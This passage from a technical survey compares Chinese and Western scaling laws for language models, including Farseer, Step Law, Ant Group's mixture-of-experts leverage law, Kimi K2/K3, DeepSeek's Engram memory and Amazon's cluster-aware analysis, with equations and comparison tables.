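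### Farseer's loss surface

DeepMind's equation adds a penalty for limited text, $B/D^{\beta}$, that is the same for every model. In Farseer, Li and colleagues let both the size of that penalty and its exponent change with the number of parameters:

$$L(N,D) = e^{-0.021N^{0.169}-0.091} + e^{88.01N^{-0.1}-6.287}\,D^{-p(N)}$$

$$p(N) = e^{-0.124N^{0.123}+0.424}$$

The first term depends only on the model. The second is the penalty for limited text, and $p(N)$ sets how fast it shrinks as the text grows. For a model with 200 million parameters, $p$ is about 0.42, so each doubling of the text removes 25% of the penalty. At 6.4 billion parameters, $p$ is about 0.21 and a doubling removes 13%. In the refitted DeepMind equation, a doubling removes 22% regardless of model size. $L$ here is the loss in bits per character, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits words.

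The equation has nine constants where DeepMind's has five. Fitting them all at once gave errors about ten times those of the team's final method, even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points. The final method fits the equation in pieces. For a fixed model size $N$, Li and colleagues took the loss at one amount of text and subtracted the loss at $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. Terms that depend only on model size cancel out, and the differences fall on a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's slope gives the exponent for that size, and its height gives the coefficient. They then looked for smooth functions of $N$ that pass through these values, subtracted the fitted text penalty from the measured losses, and fitted the remainder in the same way.

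The main grid had 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on up to 18 different amounts of text, from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The whole project took about 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

On larger or off-grid runs that the team had left out of the fit, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for DeepMind's equation fitted to the same data. The abstract calls this a 433% reduction, but the error fell by about 81%. The largest of these runs had 25.1 billion parameters, four times as many as any model in the fit, and Farseer's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47%. Accuracy depends a lot on how much larger the predicted model is than the models in the fit. The error on the team's 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60% when the fit included only models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, and 0.06% when it included models of up to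 5.4 billion.

Farseer has no minimum loss above zero like the one in DeepMind's equation, because its first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows. This makes no practical difference at 25 billion parameters, but the predicted loss will become too low at some larger size.

### Does the best ratio rise with the budget?

According to Farseer, 20 tokens per parameter is about right only for budgets between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the best ratio rises steadily beyond that. This may be because the exponent $p(N)$ falls as models grow. Each doubling of the text then removes a smaller share of the penalty, so the gains run out more slowly and adding text remains worthwhile for longer. Planners can't calculate the ratio from the printed coefficients, which are rounded too coarsely. StepFun gives the exponent in the text coefficient as −0.1, and rounding alone could change that coefficient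 threefold for its largest model.

Li and colleagues support the rising ratio by citing recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, whose developers used far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence, because developers often over-train their models on purpose. The earlier fits are also inconclusive. MiniCPM's ratio rises with the budget too, though from a much higher level, while DeepSeek's falls slightly and DeepMind's stays nearly constant.

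StepFun's parameter count is another possible source of error. Farseer leaves out both vocabulary layers, and the output layer alone would add 33% to the smallest model in the grid but only 3% to the largest. The team tried both counts, and leaving these layers out cut the error at 25.1 billion parameters to less than a quarter of what it was with them included. Leaving out the output layer had tilted OpenAI's 2020 rule towards larger models and less text per parameter, so this omission probably doesn't explain why StepFun found the opposite.

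Farseer may be more useful for comparing two ways of training. StepFun fitted one surface to models trained on 85% English text and another to models trained on 50% English text, with Chinese making up the rest. The mixture that looked better in small runs could turn out worse at a larger scale. A lab that compares its options in small runs, as Baidu's researchers had recommended, could therefore choose the wrong one for a large model.

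### A test on computer code

*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted Farseer's equation and DeepMind's to 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code. The mean relative error was 0.82% for Farseer's equation and 1.03% for DeepMind's. That gap is small given that Farseer's equation has four extra constants, especially since the team measured the errors on the same runs it used for fitting.

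Three larger runs outside the fit make a harder test. Each used about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Farseer's error | Error of DeepMind's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 | 0.95% | 3.46% |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 | 0.12% | 3.37% |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 | 1.04% | 1.70% |

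Farseer forecast all three losses more accurately. But a planner choosing among these runs would have picked the same one with either equation, because both correctly predicted the lowest loss at 150 tokens per parameter. Both also wrongly predicted a lower loss at 424 tokens per parameter than at 20.

The result shows that the best ratio depends on the kind of text. At this budget, 150 tokens per parameter clearly beat 20. Luo and colleagues tested both sides of the optimum, which MiniCPM's study did not do. They think code needs more tokens because it is so repetitive that a model must train on a lot of it to encounter something new. They repeated the 117 runs with two mixtures of code and ordinary language. According to the fitted surfaces, a 30% share of ordinary language helps small models that have little code to learn from, but makes models of about a billion parameters worse at code.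 StepFun found the same kind of reversal with English and Chinese.

The study isn't fully independent, because two of its authors, Houyi Li and Wenzhen Zheng, also worked on Step Law and Farseer, and it takes its learning rates and batch sizes from Step Law. If those settings suit some ratios better than others, the error will carry over into the loss surface.

### Step Law outside its range

Researchers at HSE University in Russia tested Step Law on models hundreds of times smaller than StepFun's. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, trained models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters on simple children's stories. Step Law's learning rate was too high in every case, typically by a factor of four. For a model with 2 million parameters and 134 million tokens, for instance, it gives 0.018, while the best rate was 0.0044. Refitting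 the same power laws gave

$$\eta = 0.0985\,N^{-0.508}\,D^{0.238}, \qquad B = 0.00036\,D^{0.931}$$

The form of the law holds up well. Romanyukov and colleagues again found that the best batch size depended on the amount of training text, with no detectable link to model size. But their exponent for batch size is much higher than StepFun's 0.571. Extended to 100 billion tokens, their small-model formula would give batches of 6.3 million tokens, nearly six times what Step Law gives. One power law evidently doesn't cover both ranges. Their setup also had a much smaller vocabulary and a different warmup. They ran each combination of settings only once.

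Tian and colleagues at Ant Group gave the law a harder test. Their mixture-of-experts model had 12 billion total parameters, activated only one in 64 of its experts, and was trained on 159 billion tokens. They scored each law once with its published coefficients and once after refitting it to their own smaller runs.

| Law | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) | Loss above Ant Group's own prediction |
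|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law, as published | 0.00032 | 1.4 million | 0.90% |
| Step Law, refitted | 0.00090 | 5.1 million | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek, as published | 0.00086 | 1.5 million | 0.72% |
| DeepSeek, refitted | 0.00081 | 2.7 million | 0.14% |
| Ant Group | 0.00069 | 5.8 million | – |

As published, Step Law did slightly worse than the DeepSeek formulas it was meant to improve on. Refitting removed most of the error, but it also made the learning rate depend much less on model size (an exponent of −0.17 instead of −0.71) and practically not at all on the amount of text. Tian and colleagues also report that the best learning rate barely changed when they moved compute from parameters to text at a fixed compute budget and sparsity. Their evidence therefore supports DeepSeek's choice to predict the learning rate from compute, though they agree with StepFun that the amount of text matters most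 for batch size.

Ant Group tested only one target model and, like StepFun, was evaluating its own law. It also used a different optimizer, Muon, and a different learning-rate schedule, either of which could shift the best settings. The test weakens the claim that a lab can apply StepFun's published formula to any model without tuning, but it doesn't refute Step Law for the dense models StepFun trained.

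Step Law also assumes that training starts from scratch. Developers often take a finished model and train it further on new text, which they call continued pre-training. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, a study led by Meituan, give the existing model credit for what it already knows. They measure its loss on the new text, $L_{\text{init}}$, and use a fitted compute law to work out how much training from scratch would have reached that loss:

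$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{L_{\text{init}} - L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{new}}$$

$L_0$ is the irreducible loss, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the compute for the additional training. The total then determines the learning rate and batch size. For an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 6 trillion tokens, $C_{\text{pre}}$ was $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the compute the original training would have taken. With 55 billion new tokens, the method gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 768 sequences, and the model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks. Ignoring the earlier training doubled the learning rate and cut the batch to 256 sequences, and the average fell to 50.4.

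Zhou and colleagues did not test Step Law itself. For 8 billion parameters and 55 billion tokens, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.00031, six times the rate they recommend. But they tried 0.0005 with the larger batch, and the average dropped to 47.6. Their own law is based on only nine combinations of settings, on models of 100 million and 500 million parameters. Counting all of the original training compute instead of $C_{\text{pre}}$ gave an average of 51.1. The test therefore shows that earlier training matters, but gives little evidence that their way of measuring it is the best.

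## Laws for sparse models at Ant Group, Moonshot and DeepSeek

StepFun's loss equation, like DeepMind's, predicts loss from a number of parameters and a number of tokens. That is enough to plan a dense model, which runs all its parameters on every token, so $N$ fixes both how much the model can store and how much compute each token takes. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two. With $N_a$ activated parameters, training takes roughly

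$$C \approx 6N_aD$$

and the total number of parameters doesn't appear. A lab can keep adding experts that sit idle on most tokens without using more training compute. The 2020 OpenAI and 2022 DeepMind papers, both about dense models, give no advice on how many to add, and neither does the law Tencent used for Hunyuan-Large. In July 2025 two Chinese developers, Ant Group and Moonshot AI, published laws for how much of a model should run on each token.

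### Earlier laws for routed models

Western researchers had worked on this question for three years by then. Clark and colleagues at DeepMind published scaling laws for routed models in 2022, the same year as Chinchilla. They varied the model size and the number of experts but kept the amount of training text fixed, and concluded that experts save compute only up to a certain model size. In 2024 Ludziejewski and colleagues, a group centred on Warsaw, also varied the amount of text and found that splitting experts into smaller ones always lowered the loss. Abnar and colleagues at Apple reported in early 2025 that larger, sparser models do better for a fixed amount of compute. A second study from the Warsaw group found that MoE models could beat dense ones even when memory was limited.

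This history comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study by the Ant Group team that later compared learning rates across MoE designs. They argue that DeepMind's ceiling came from the fixed amount of text. To check, they fitted allocation laws to dense models and to one MoE design on the same data. With $M$ as the training compute per token, as in DeepSeek's 2024 study, they got

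$$M_{\mathrm{dense}} = 0.0655\,C^{0.5422}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{MoE}} = 0.1915\,C^{0.5095}$$

At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the best MoE model uses 44% less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as much text. If both train on the same amount of text, the MoE model is under-trained and looks worse than it should. The MoE exponent is very close to one half, so DeepMind's advice to increase model size and text equally seems to apply to MoE models too.

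### Ant Group's efficiency leverage

Ant Group's team wanted a single number for how much compute an MoE design saves. They defined efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute the MoE model needs to reach the same loss:

$$EL = \frac{C_{\mathrm{dense}}}{C_{\mathrm{MoE}}}$$

A leverage of 2 means that the MoE model needs half the compute. The leverage depends mainly on two properties of the design. The activation ratio $A$ is the share of experts that run on each token, counting the shared experts that run on all of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 specialised experts, of which 8 run on each token, and one shared expert, so $A = 9/257$, or 3.5%. Granularity $G$ measures how finely the designer has divided the experts:

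$$G = \frac{2\,d_{\mathrm{model}}}{d_{\mathrm{expert}}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the width of the model and $d_{\mathrm{expert}}$ the width of the hidden layer inside one expert. A higher $G$ means smaller experts.

The team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. They first fitted formulas for the learning rate, batch size and compute allocation, so that bad settings would not skew the comparison. Then they varied one property at a time, at budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

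Ant Group held compute per token constant and increased the number of experts until only 0.8% of them ran on each token. The loss fell throughout. As the experts got smaller, the loss first fell and then rose, and it was lowest at a granularity ($G$) of about 12. The Warsaw group had found no such turning point, but its definition of granularity gives experts twice as large for the same value of $G$, so Ant Group had tested smaller experts. The best expert size was larger when the router spread tokens unevenly among the experts. The number of shared experts had only a small effect, and the team recommends having one.

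The joint law is

$$EL = \hat{A}^{\,a + d\log_{10} C + \gamma(\log_2 G)^2 + \beta\log_2 G}, \qquad \hat{A} \approx A + 0.0163$$

with $a = 1.23$, $d = -0.0761$, $\gamma = 0.0167$ and $\beta = -0.117$. (These are the bases of the logarithms that reproduce the paper's results.) For a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOP, an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, $\hat{A}$ is 0.0473 and

$$EL = 0.0473^{\,1.23 - 1.674 + 0.215 - 0.419} = 0.0473^{-0.649} \approx 7.2$$

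The paper's main prediction is that such a model needs less than a seventh of the compute a dense model needs. The next table shows the law's predictions at a granularity of 12.

| Share of experts that run | Leverage at $10^{20}$ FLOP | At $10^{22}$ FLOP | At $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

The 0.0163 in $\hat{A}$ comes from a correction that Ant Group took from DeepMind's 2022 laws, which reduces the benefit of each additional expert. Even with an unlimited number of idle experts, the leverage at $10^{22}$ FLOP would level off at about 14. Contrary to DeepMind's conclusion, the leverage grows with the budget, by about a quarter for every tenfold increase at 3.1% activation. The last column is speculative, because $10^{24}$ FLOP is over 3,000 times the largest budget in these experiments.

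### The test at 17.5 billion parameters

To test the prediction, the team built Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for Ant Group's Ling-2.0 series. It has 17.5 billion parameters and activates 0.85 billion of them, using 12 of 384 specialised experts and one shared expert, for an activation ratio of 3.4%. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. Since the dense model has 7.2 times as many activated parameters, Tian and colleagues conclude that the leverage is above 7.

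That conclusion is based on activated parameters as a measure of compute, which leaves out attention. Both models support sequences of 8,192 tokens. If they were also trained at that length, DeepSeek's formula for compute per token, $6N + 12\,l\,d\,n$, gives $9.1 \times 10^9$ FLOP for Ling-mini-beta and $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ for the dense model. Attention accounts for 44% of the compute in the small MoE model and 24% in the dense one. The dense model then uses 5.2 times as much compute per token as Ling-mini-beta, or 5.9 times if the attention term is halved to correct the formula's overcount. That saving is still large, but somewhat smaller than the law predicts.

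Over-training shouldn't favour either model much, because both trained on about three times the compute-optimal amount of text under Ant Group's allocation laws. The benchmark average hides some big differences. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the MoE model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, but the MoE model led by 16 points on one programming test.

### Kimi K2 and the step to 384 experts

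Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, used its sparsity law to change a design it had taken largely from DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters and the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number that run, not counting the shared expert. In small-scale experiments, it kept 8 experts running on each token and varied only the total. Models with more experts consistently had a lower loss.

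The report calculates the saving by comparing the compute each design needs to reach a validation loss of 1.5 with the compute needed at sparsity 48. The last column of the table shows the saving Ant Group's law would give for the same changes, at budgets of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP and the released model's granularity of 7.

| Sparsity | Experts | Compute relative to sparsity 48, Moonshot | Same, by Ant Group's law |
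|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.69 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| 16 | 128 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 256 | 1.15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

Ant Group's law and Moonshot's measurements agree well on the saving from increasing the number of experts from DeepSeek-V3's 256 to 384, as Moonshot did. This is good evidence that the saving is real, since the two companies used different data and optimizers. For the least sparse design, Ant Group's law gives a larger saving than Moonshot measured.

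Moonshot's report says that the scaling analysis motivated the increase to 384 experts, an unusually direct link between a law and a model. In Moonshot's figures, compute falls roughly as the 0.3 power of sparsity, so each doubling of the experts divides the compute by about 1.2. The law didn't determine where to stop, because the gains showed no sign of running out. The experiments included a sparsity of 64, but Moonshot chose 48 because more experts make the training infrastructure more complex.

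Moonshot made a similar trade-off for attention, which a Transformer splits into parallel parts called heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer. In experiments at $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ to $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, Moonshot found that doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. With 384 experts and an input of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would raise the compute for running the model by 83%. Moonshot kept 64, accepting a slightly higher loss so that the model would need much less compute on long inputs.

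The law holds the number of activated parameters constant, so it cannot explain why K2 activates 32.6 billion parameters or why Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Applying the law to K2 also requires a long extrapolation, because K2's training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much as the largest of these experiments.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and runs 16 of 896 experts on each token, a sparsity of 56. According to the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026), K3 improves on K2's "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), repeats the figure in its abstract and attributes the gain to the new architecture together with better training and data.

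If K2's law still applies, raising the sparsity from 48 to 56 would divide the compute by only about 1.05. Measured by parameters instead of experts, K3 is less sparse than K2, since it activates 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, compared with 3.1% for K2. Most of the gain must therefore come from other changes, and a combined figure doesn't show which ones. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the technical report by Diogenes / Oratis, says the report discusses Moonshot's method for scaling laws.

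In an ordinary MoE model, each selected expert receives a full-width copy of the token's internal state, so traffic between chips grows with the number of experts that run. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that K3's specialised experts work on a compressed copy instead, which made it possible to have 896 of them. Moonshot also had to develop a new way to balance the load between so many experts, and it recommends running the model on at least 64 connected chips.

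### DeepSeek's law for a lookup memory

DeepSeek asked whether all the idle parameters should be experts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026), a study by DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced a module called Engram. Much of language consists of fixed phrases and names, and a Transformer uses several of its early layers to work out what a common name of several tokens refers to. Engram stores such patterns in a large table. It converts the last few tokens into positions in the table by fixed arithmetic, reads the vectors stored there, and passes them through a gate that suppresses them if they don't fit the context. It reads the same number of entries for every token, so a bigger table adds parameters without adding compute.

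This gives the planner a new quantity to divide. The inactive parameters, $P_{\mathrm{sparse}} = P_{\mathrm{total}} - P_{\mathrm{activated}}$, can go to experts or to the table:

$$P_{\mathrm{experts}} = \rho\,P_{\mathrm{sparse}}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{Engram}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\mathrm{sparse}}$$

Cheng and colleagues varied $\rho$ at two budgets, keeping the total and activated parameters fixed at each. The models had 5.7 billion parameters at $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and 9.9 billion at $6 \times 10^{20}$, with about a tenth activated in both cases. The loss followed a U-shaped curve at both budgets and was lowest when 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters were in the table. A model with about 60% of them there did as well as one with experts alone.

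At the larger budget, the best split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Under the refitted DeepMind equation, about 15% more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. Moonshot gained roughly as much by going from 256 experts to 384. The comparison is loose because the equation describes dense models with a different tokenizer. Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every split. Ant Group later found that the best settings depend on the fraction of experts that run, which changes with $\rho$, so tuning each model separately might shift the best split slightly.

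They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram and an MoE model of the same size and compute. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, 5.0 points higher on the reasoning problems in BBH, and 3.0 points higher on a programming test. The researchers think this is because the table frees the early layers from recalling phrases, leaving more of the network for reasoning.

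In a further experiment, they dropped the limit on total parameters. They kept an MoE model of about 3 billion parameters fixed and enlarged its table to about 13 billion parameters, and the loss kept falling along a power law. The 20% to 25% share is therefore best when the total number of parameters is fixed, but a lab may do better with a larger table if memory for it is cheap.

### DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash

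DeepSeek's next large models did not include Engram. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Its introduction mainly explains the design by the computing resources needed to process very long texts. Unlike the 2024 report, which centred on a scaling study, it lists no section on scaling laws in its table of contents, which gives no sign of a published fit behind the two sizes.

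*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the first of these models to include the table. The model has 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in Engram, and activates 8 billion while processing a prompt and 16 billion while generating text. The table holds about 27% of the inactive parameters, slightly more than the 20% to 25% that worked best in the January experiments. DeepSeek may well have used that result to choose the table's size, but the main evidence is that the two numbers are close, and DeepSeek would have had to extrapolate the law well beyond its data. The models in the experiments had about 10 times as many total parameters as activated ones, while V4.1-Flash has 47 times as many as it activates when generating text.

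The next table compares the amount of text used to train several models with the optimum under Ant Group's MoE allocation law, taking compute as $6N_aD$. The law comes from one design at budgets up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Model | Share of parameters activated | Tokens | Tokens per activated parameter | Tokens relative to Ant Group's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
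| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 2.7 times |
| Kimi K2 | 3.1% | 15.5 trillion | 475 | 2.9 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 670 | 3.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 6.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.1% | 45 trillion | 2,800 | 7.1 times |

The three models with the most activated parameters trained on about three times the optimal number of tokens, and the two Flash models on about seven times, so all five are over-trained. By DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, V4-Pro would look over-trained by a factor of more than 30, so estimates of over-training for an MoE model depend heavily on the ratio used.

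### When the cluster sets the limit

If loss keeps falling as a lab adds idle experts, a law that counts only training compute will always predict the lowest loss for the sparsest model tested. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, found this pattern in a law fitted to MoE models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At every budget examined, the model with the lowest predicted loss was the sparsest in the data, with 98.5% of its parameters idle.

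They point out that a lab pays for time on chips, and that a chip never reaches its peak speed. The compute a cluster can deliver is

$$C_{\mathrm{deliverable}} = F_{\mathrm{peak}} \times n_{\mathrm{chips}} \times T \times \mathrm{MFU} \times \eta$$

where $F_{\mathrm{peak}}$ is the peak speed of one chip, $T$ the length of the training period and $\eta$ the share of that time not lost to failures and other interruptions. MFU, or model FLOPs utilization, is the fraction of peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. It depends on the design. With more experts, each one gets fewer tokens at a time, and chips handle many small calculations less efficiently than a few large ones. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them.

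Sarkar and colleagues measured these costs on Nvidia B200 chips and built a model that predicts a design's MFU. In one example, a lab has 32 chips for five days and a plan that needs $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Designs with more than 96% of their parameters idle run too slowly to finish in time. When the researchers instead gave each design as much text as it could process in the five days, a less sparse design did best, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest. The best design would be different for a different cluster.

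On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful calculation as the least sparse, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest. If the 1.70-fold slowdown applied to Moonshot's designs, it would cancel the 1.69-fold saving that Moonshot measured between sparsity 8 and sparsity 48. The Amazon team also trained models of up to 250 billion parameters to test its rankings. As the team had predicted, the order by loss reversed when it compared the models by hardware time instead of theoretical compute.

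Sarkar and colleagues criticise the K2 report for treating its scaling law and the tuning of its training system separately. This describes the method fairly, but Moonshot did stop at 384 experts because of the infrastructure, using judgment to make the trade-off that the Amazon team calculates. Ant Group's researchers also acknowledge that FLOP counts don't capture real hardware costs.

There is also a deeper disagreement about very large budgets. In Ant Group's law, the advantage of MoE models keeps growing with compute. Amazon's law includes a penalty for idle parameters that remains however large the model and the dataset become:

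$$L \to 0.3129 + \frac{0.1828}{(1-S)^{0.1249}}$$

$S$ is the idle share of the parameters. The limit is 0.50 for a dense model and 0.60 for one with 97% of its parameters idle, so a dense model would eventually outperform a sparse one, much as DeepMind's researchers thought in 2022. Neither law is reliable at the limit, because it is far beyond any experiment and the data do not determine most of these coefficients individually.

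Engineering can also change the limit set by the cluster. K3's compressed experts reduce the traffic that slows sparse models, and Engram avoids some of the need for chip memory when a model is in use. The positions in Engram's table depend only on the input tokens, so the system can fetch entries from ordinary server memory before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues found that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3%. During training, however, they spread the table across the chips, so a lab still has to fit it on the cluster.

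## What the Chinese studies kept, what they changed and what they decided

Ant Group, Moonshot and DeepSeek took little from the two original papers when they fitted scaling laws to sparse models, though earlier Chinese studies took more. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) cites both papers where it describes laws for the learning rate and batch size. The start-up 01.AI chose its model's size on other grounds and, in *Yi* (2024), uses Chinchilla's optimum only for comparison.

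| Developer or model | Taken from OpenAI | Taken from DeepMind | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 | No equation | Nothing (too early) | – |
| WeLM, GLM-130B | No equation | Advice to train on more text | – |
| Baichuan 2 | Loss formula with a floor | Nothing | Fitted it to text |
| Meituan's 2024 study | Loss formula, batch-size theory | Nothing | A procedure for measuring the constants again |
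| DeepSeek LLM | Nothing | IsoFLOP method | Compute per token instead of parameters |
| MiniCPM | Batch-size theory | Loss equation | One long run in place of many short ones |
| MAP-Neo | Nothing | Loss equation | An extra term for text |
| Yi | Nothing | Chinchilla's optimum, as a yardstick | – |
| Hunyuan-Large | Batch-size theory | IsoFLOP method | A new compute formula for MoE models |
| Qwen2.5 | Cited, details unpublished | Cited, details unpublished | Laws for training settings |
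| StepFun | Nothing | Loss equation | A text penalty that varies with model size |
| Ant Group, Kimi K2 | Nothing | Ant Group: a correction from the 2022 laws for routed models | Laws for the share of experts that run |

These developers found OpenAI's theory of batch size more useful than OpenAI's other results. None of them is known to have used OpenAI's allocation rule to size a model, not even Meituan, whose researchers defended the 2020 equations. Later Chinese studies also borrowed from earlier ones. Ant Group, for example, used DeepSeek's measure of compute per token.

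### Eight plans for one budget

Suppose a lab has $10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly twice what DeepMind used for Chinchilla and about a third of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, $C = 6N \times 20N$, so

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{10^{24}}{120}} \approx 91 \text{ billion}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.8 \text{ trillion}$$

DeepSeek's law gives the compute per token, which the lab has to divide by six to get an approximate number of parameters:

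$$N \approx \frac{0.1715 \times (10^{24})^{0.5243}}{6} \approx 109 \text{ billion}$$

Tencent's law gives the activated parameters directly, as $0.0059 \times (10^{24})^{0.5305}$, or about 32 billion. The table adds the other laws whose published coefficients are precise enough to use. Ant Group's parameter counts are again the compute per token divided by six.

| Law | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
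|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 725 billion | 0.23 trillion | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla's ratio | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 109 billion | 1.5 trillion | 14 |
| Ant Group, dense models | 112 billion | 1.5 trillion | 13 |
| MiniCPM, fixed ratio of 192 | 29 billion | 5.7 trillion | 192 |
| MiniCPM, its own formula | 22 billion | 7.4 trillion | 330 |
| Tencent, MoE models | 32 billion activated | 3.2 trillion | 100 |
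| Ant Group, MoE models | 54 billion activated | 3.1 trillion | 57 |

DeepSeek's and Ant Group's scaling laws for dense models agree to within 3%, although the two labs used different data and worked a year and a half apart. Both laws recommend a slightly larger model than Chinchilla's ratio does. Under the refitted DeepMind equation, the losses from these two laws and Chinchilla's ratio are within about 0.01% of one another, so a planner could use any of the three. The fixed ratio of 192 raises the loss by 0.6% and wastes more than a third of the compute, while OpenAI's rule raises it by 2% and wastes about three quarters.

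### Where the spread comes from

Tencent's and Ant Group's MoE plans use almost the same amount of text, but Ant Group's has 22 billion more activated parameters. Nearly all of that gap comes from how the two companies count compute. Tencent counts 9.59 FLOP per activated parameter per token because it includes attention. Dividing Ant Group's compute figure by six to get activated parameters leaves attention out. With 9.59 instead of six, Ant Group's law gives 34 billion activated parameters, close to Tencent's 32 billion.

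The choice of which parameters to count matters even more when someone applies a tokens-per-parameter ratio from dense models to an MoE model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* multiplies all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 by 20 and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. But DeepSeek used about 400 tokens per activated parameter. The match is probably a coincidence, because most of the model's parameters are inactive for any given token.

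Tencent's plan also needs a correction for batch size, because its law takes the minimum compute and a real run uses more. A detail in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) makes it possible to estimate how much more. Tencent set the learning rate of the 16 specialised experts at about 0.31 of the shared expert's. (It prints the fraction the other way up, but the text makes clear that the specialised experts get the lower rate.) If $b$ is the batch size divided by $B_{\mathrm{noise}}$, Tencent's learning-rate formula gives

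$$\frac{1 + b}{4 + b/4} = 0.31 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 0.26$$

$B_{\mathrm{noise}}$ is roughly the critical batch size, so a real run would need about 1.26 times the minimum compute and the minimum text. For an actual budget of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the plan becomes 28 billion activated parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens.

For Hunyuan-Large, the law's 5.6 trillion tokens become 7.06 trillion, almost exactly the 7 trillion Tencent used. Tencent says it chose 7 trillion to use as much data as it could within the flat part of the curve, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Tencent used the law to set the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

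Architecture also affects how much text a model needs. Ant Group fitted dense and MoE models on the same data with the same method, and at this budget its MoE model needs 2.1 times as much text as its dense model. The law from Fudan University and Xiaohongshu gives only 2.0 trillion tokens at the same budget, so not every MoE design needs that much.

The choice of training data can change the estimated best model size by nearly as much as all the differences above. DeepSeek measured scaling exponents on three datasets. If the best model size at its largest experimental budget was the same on all three, those exponents would give best sizes of 60 billion to 169 billion parameters at $10^{24}$ FLOP. That range may be too wide, since Porian and colleagues got a lower exponent on one of the datasets.

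The learning-rate schedule matters mainly because labs extrapolate so far. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, but that changes the recommended model size by about a third when extrapolated from $10^{20}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Shortening OpenAI's warmup changed the exponent by about 0.10, which changes the recommended size by a factor of 2.5 over the same range.

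None of this accounts well for the much smaller model in MiniCPM's plans, which most likely comes from extrapolating to untested ratios.

### Why methods travel better than coefficients

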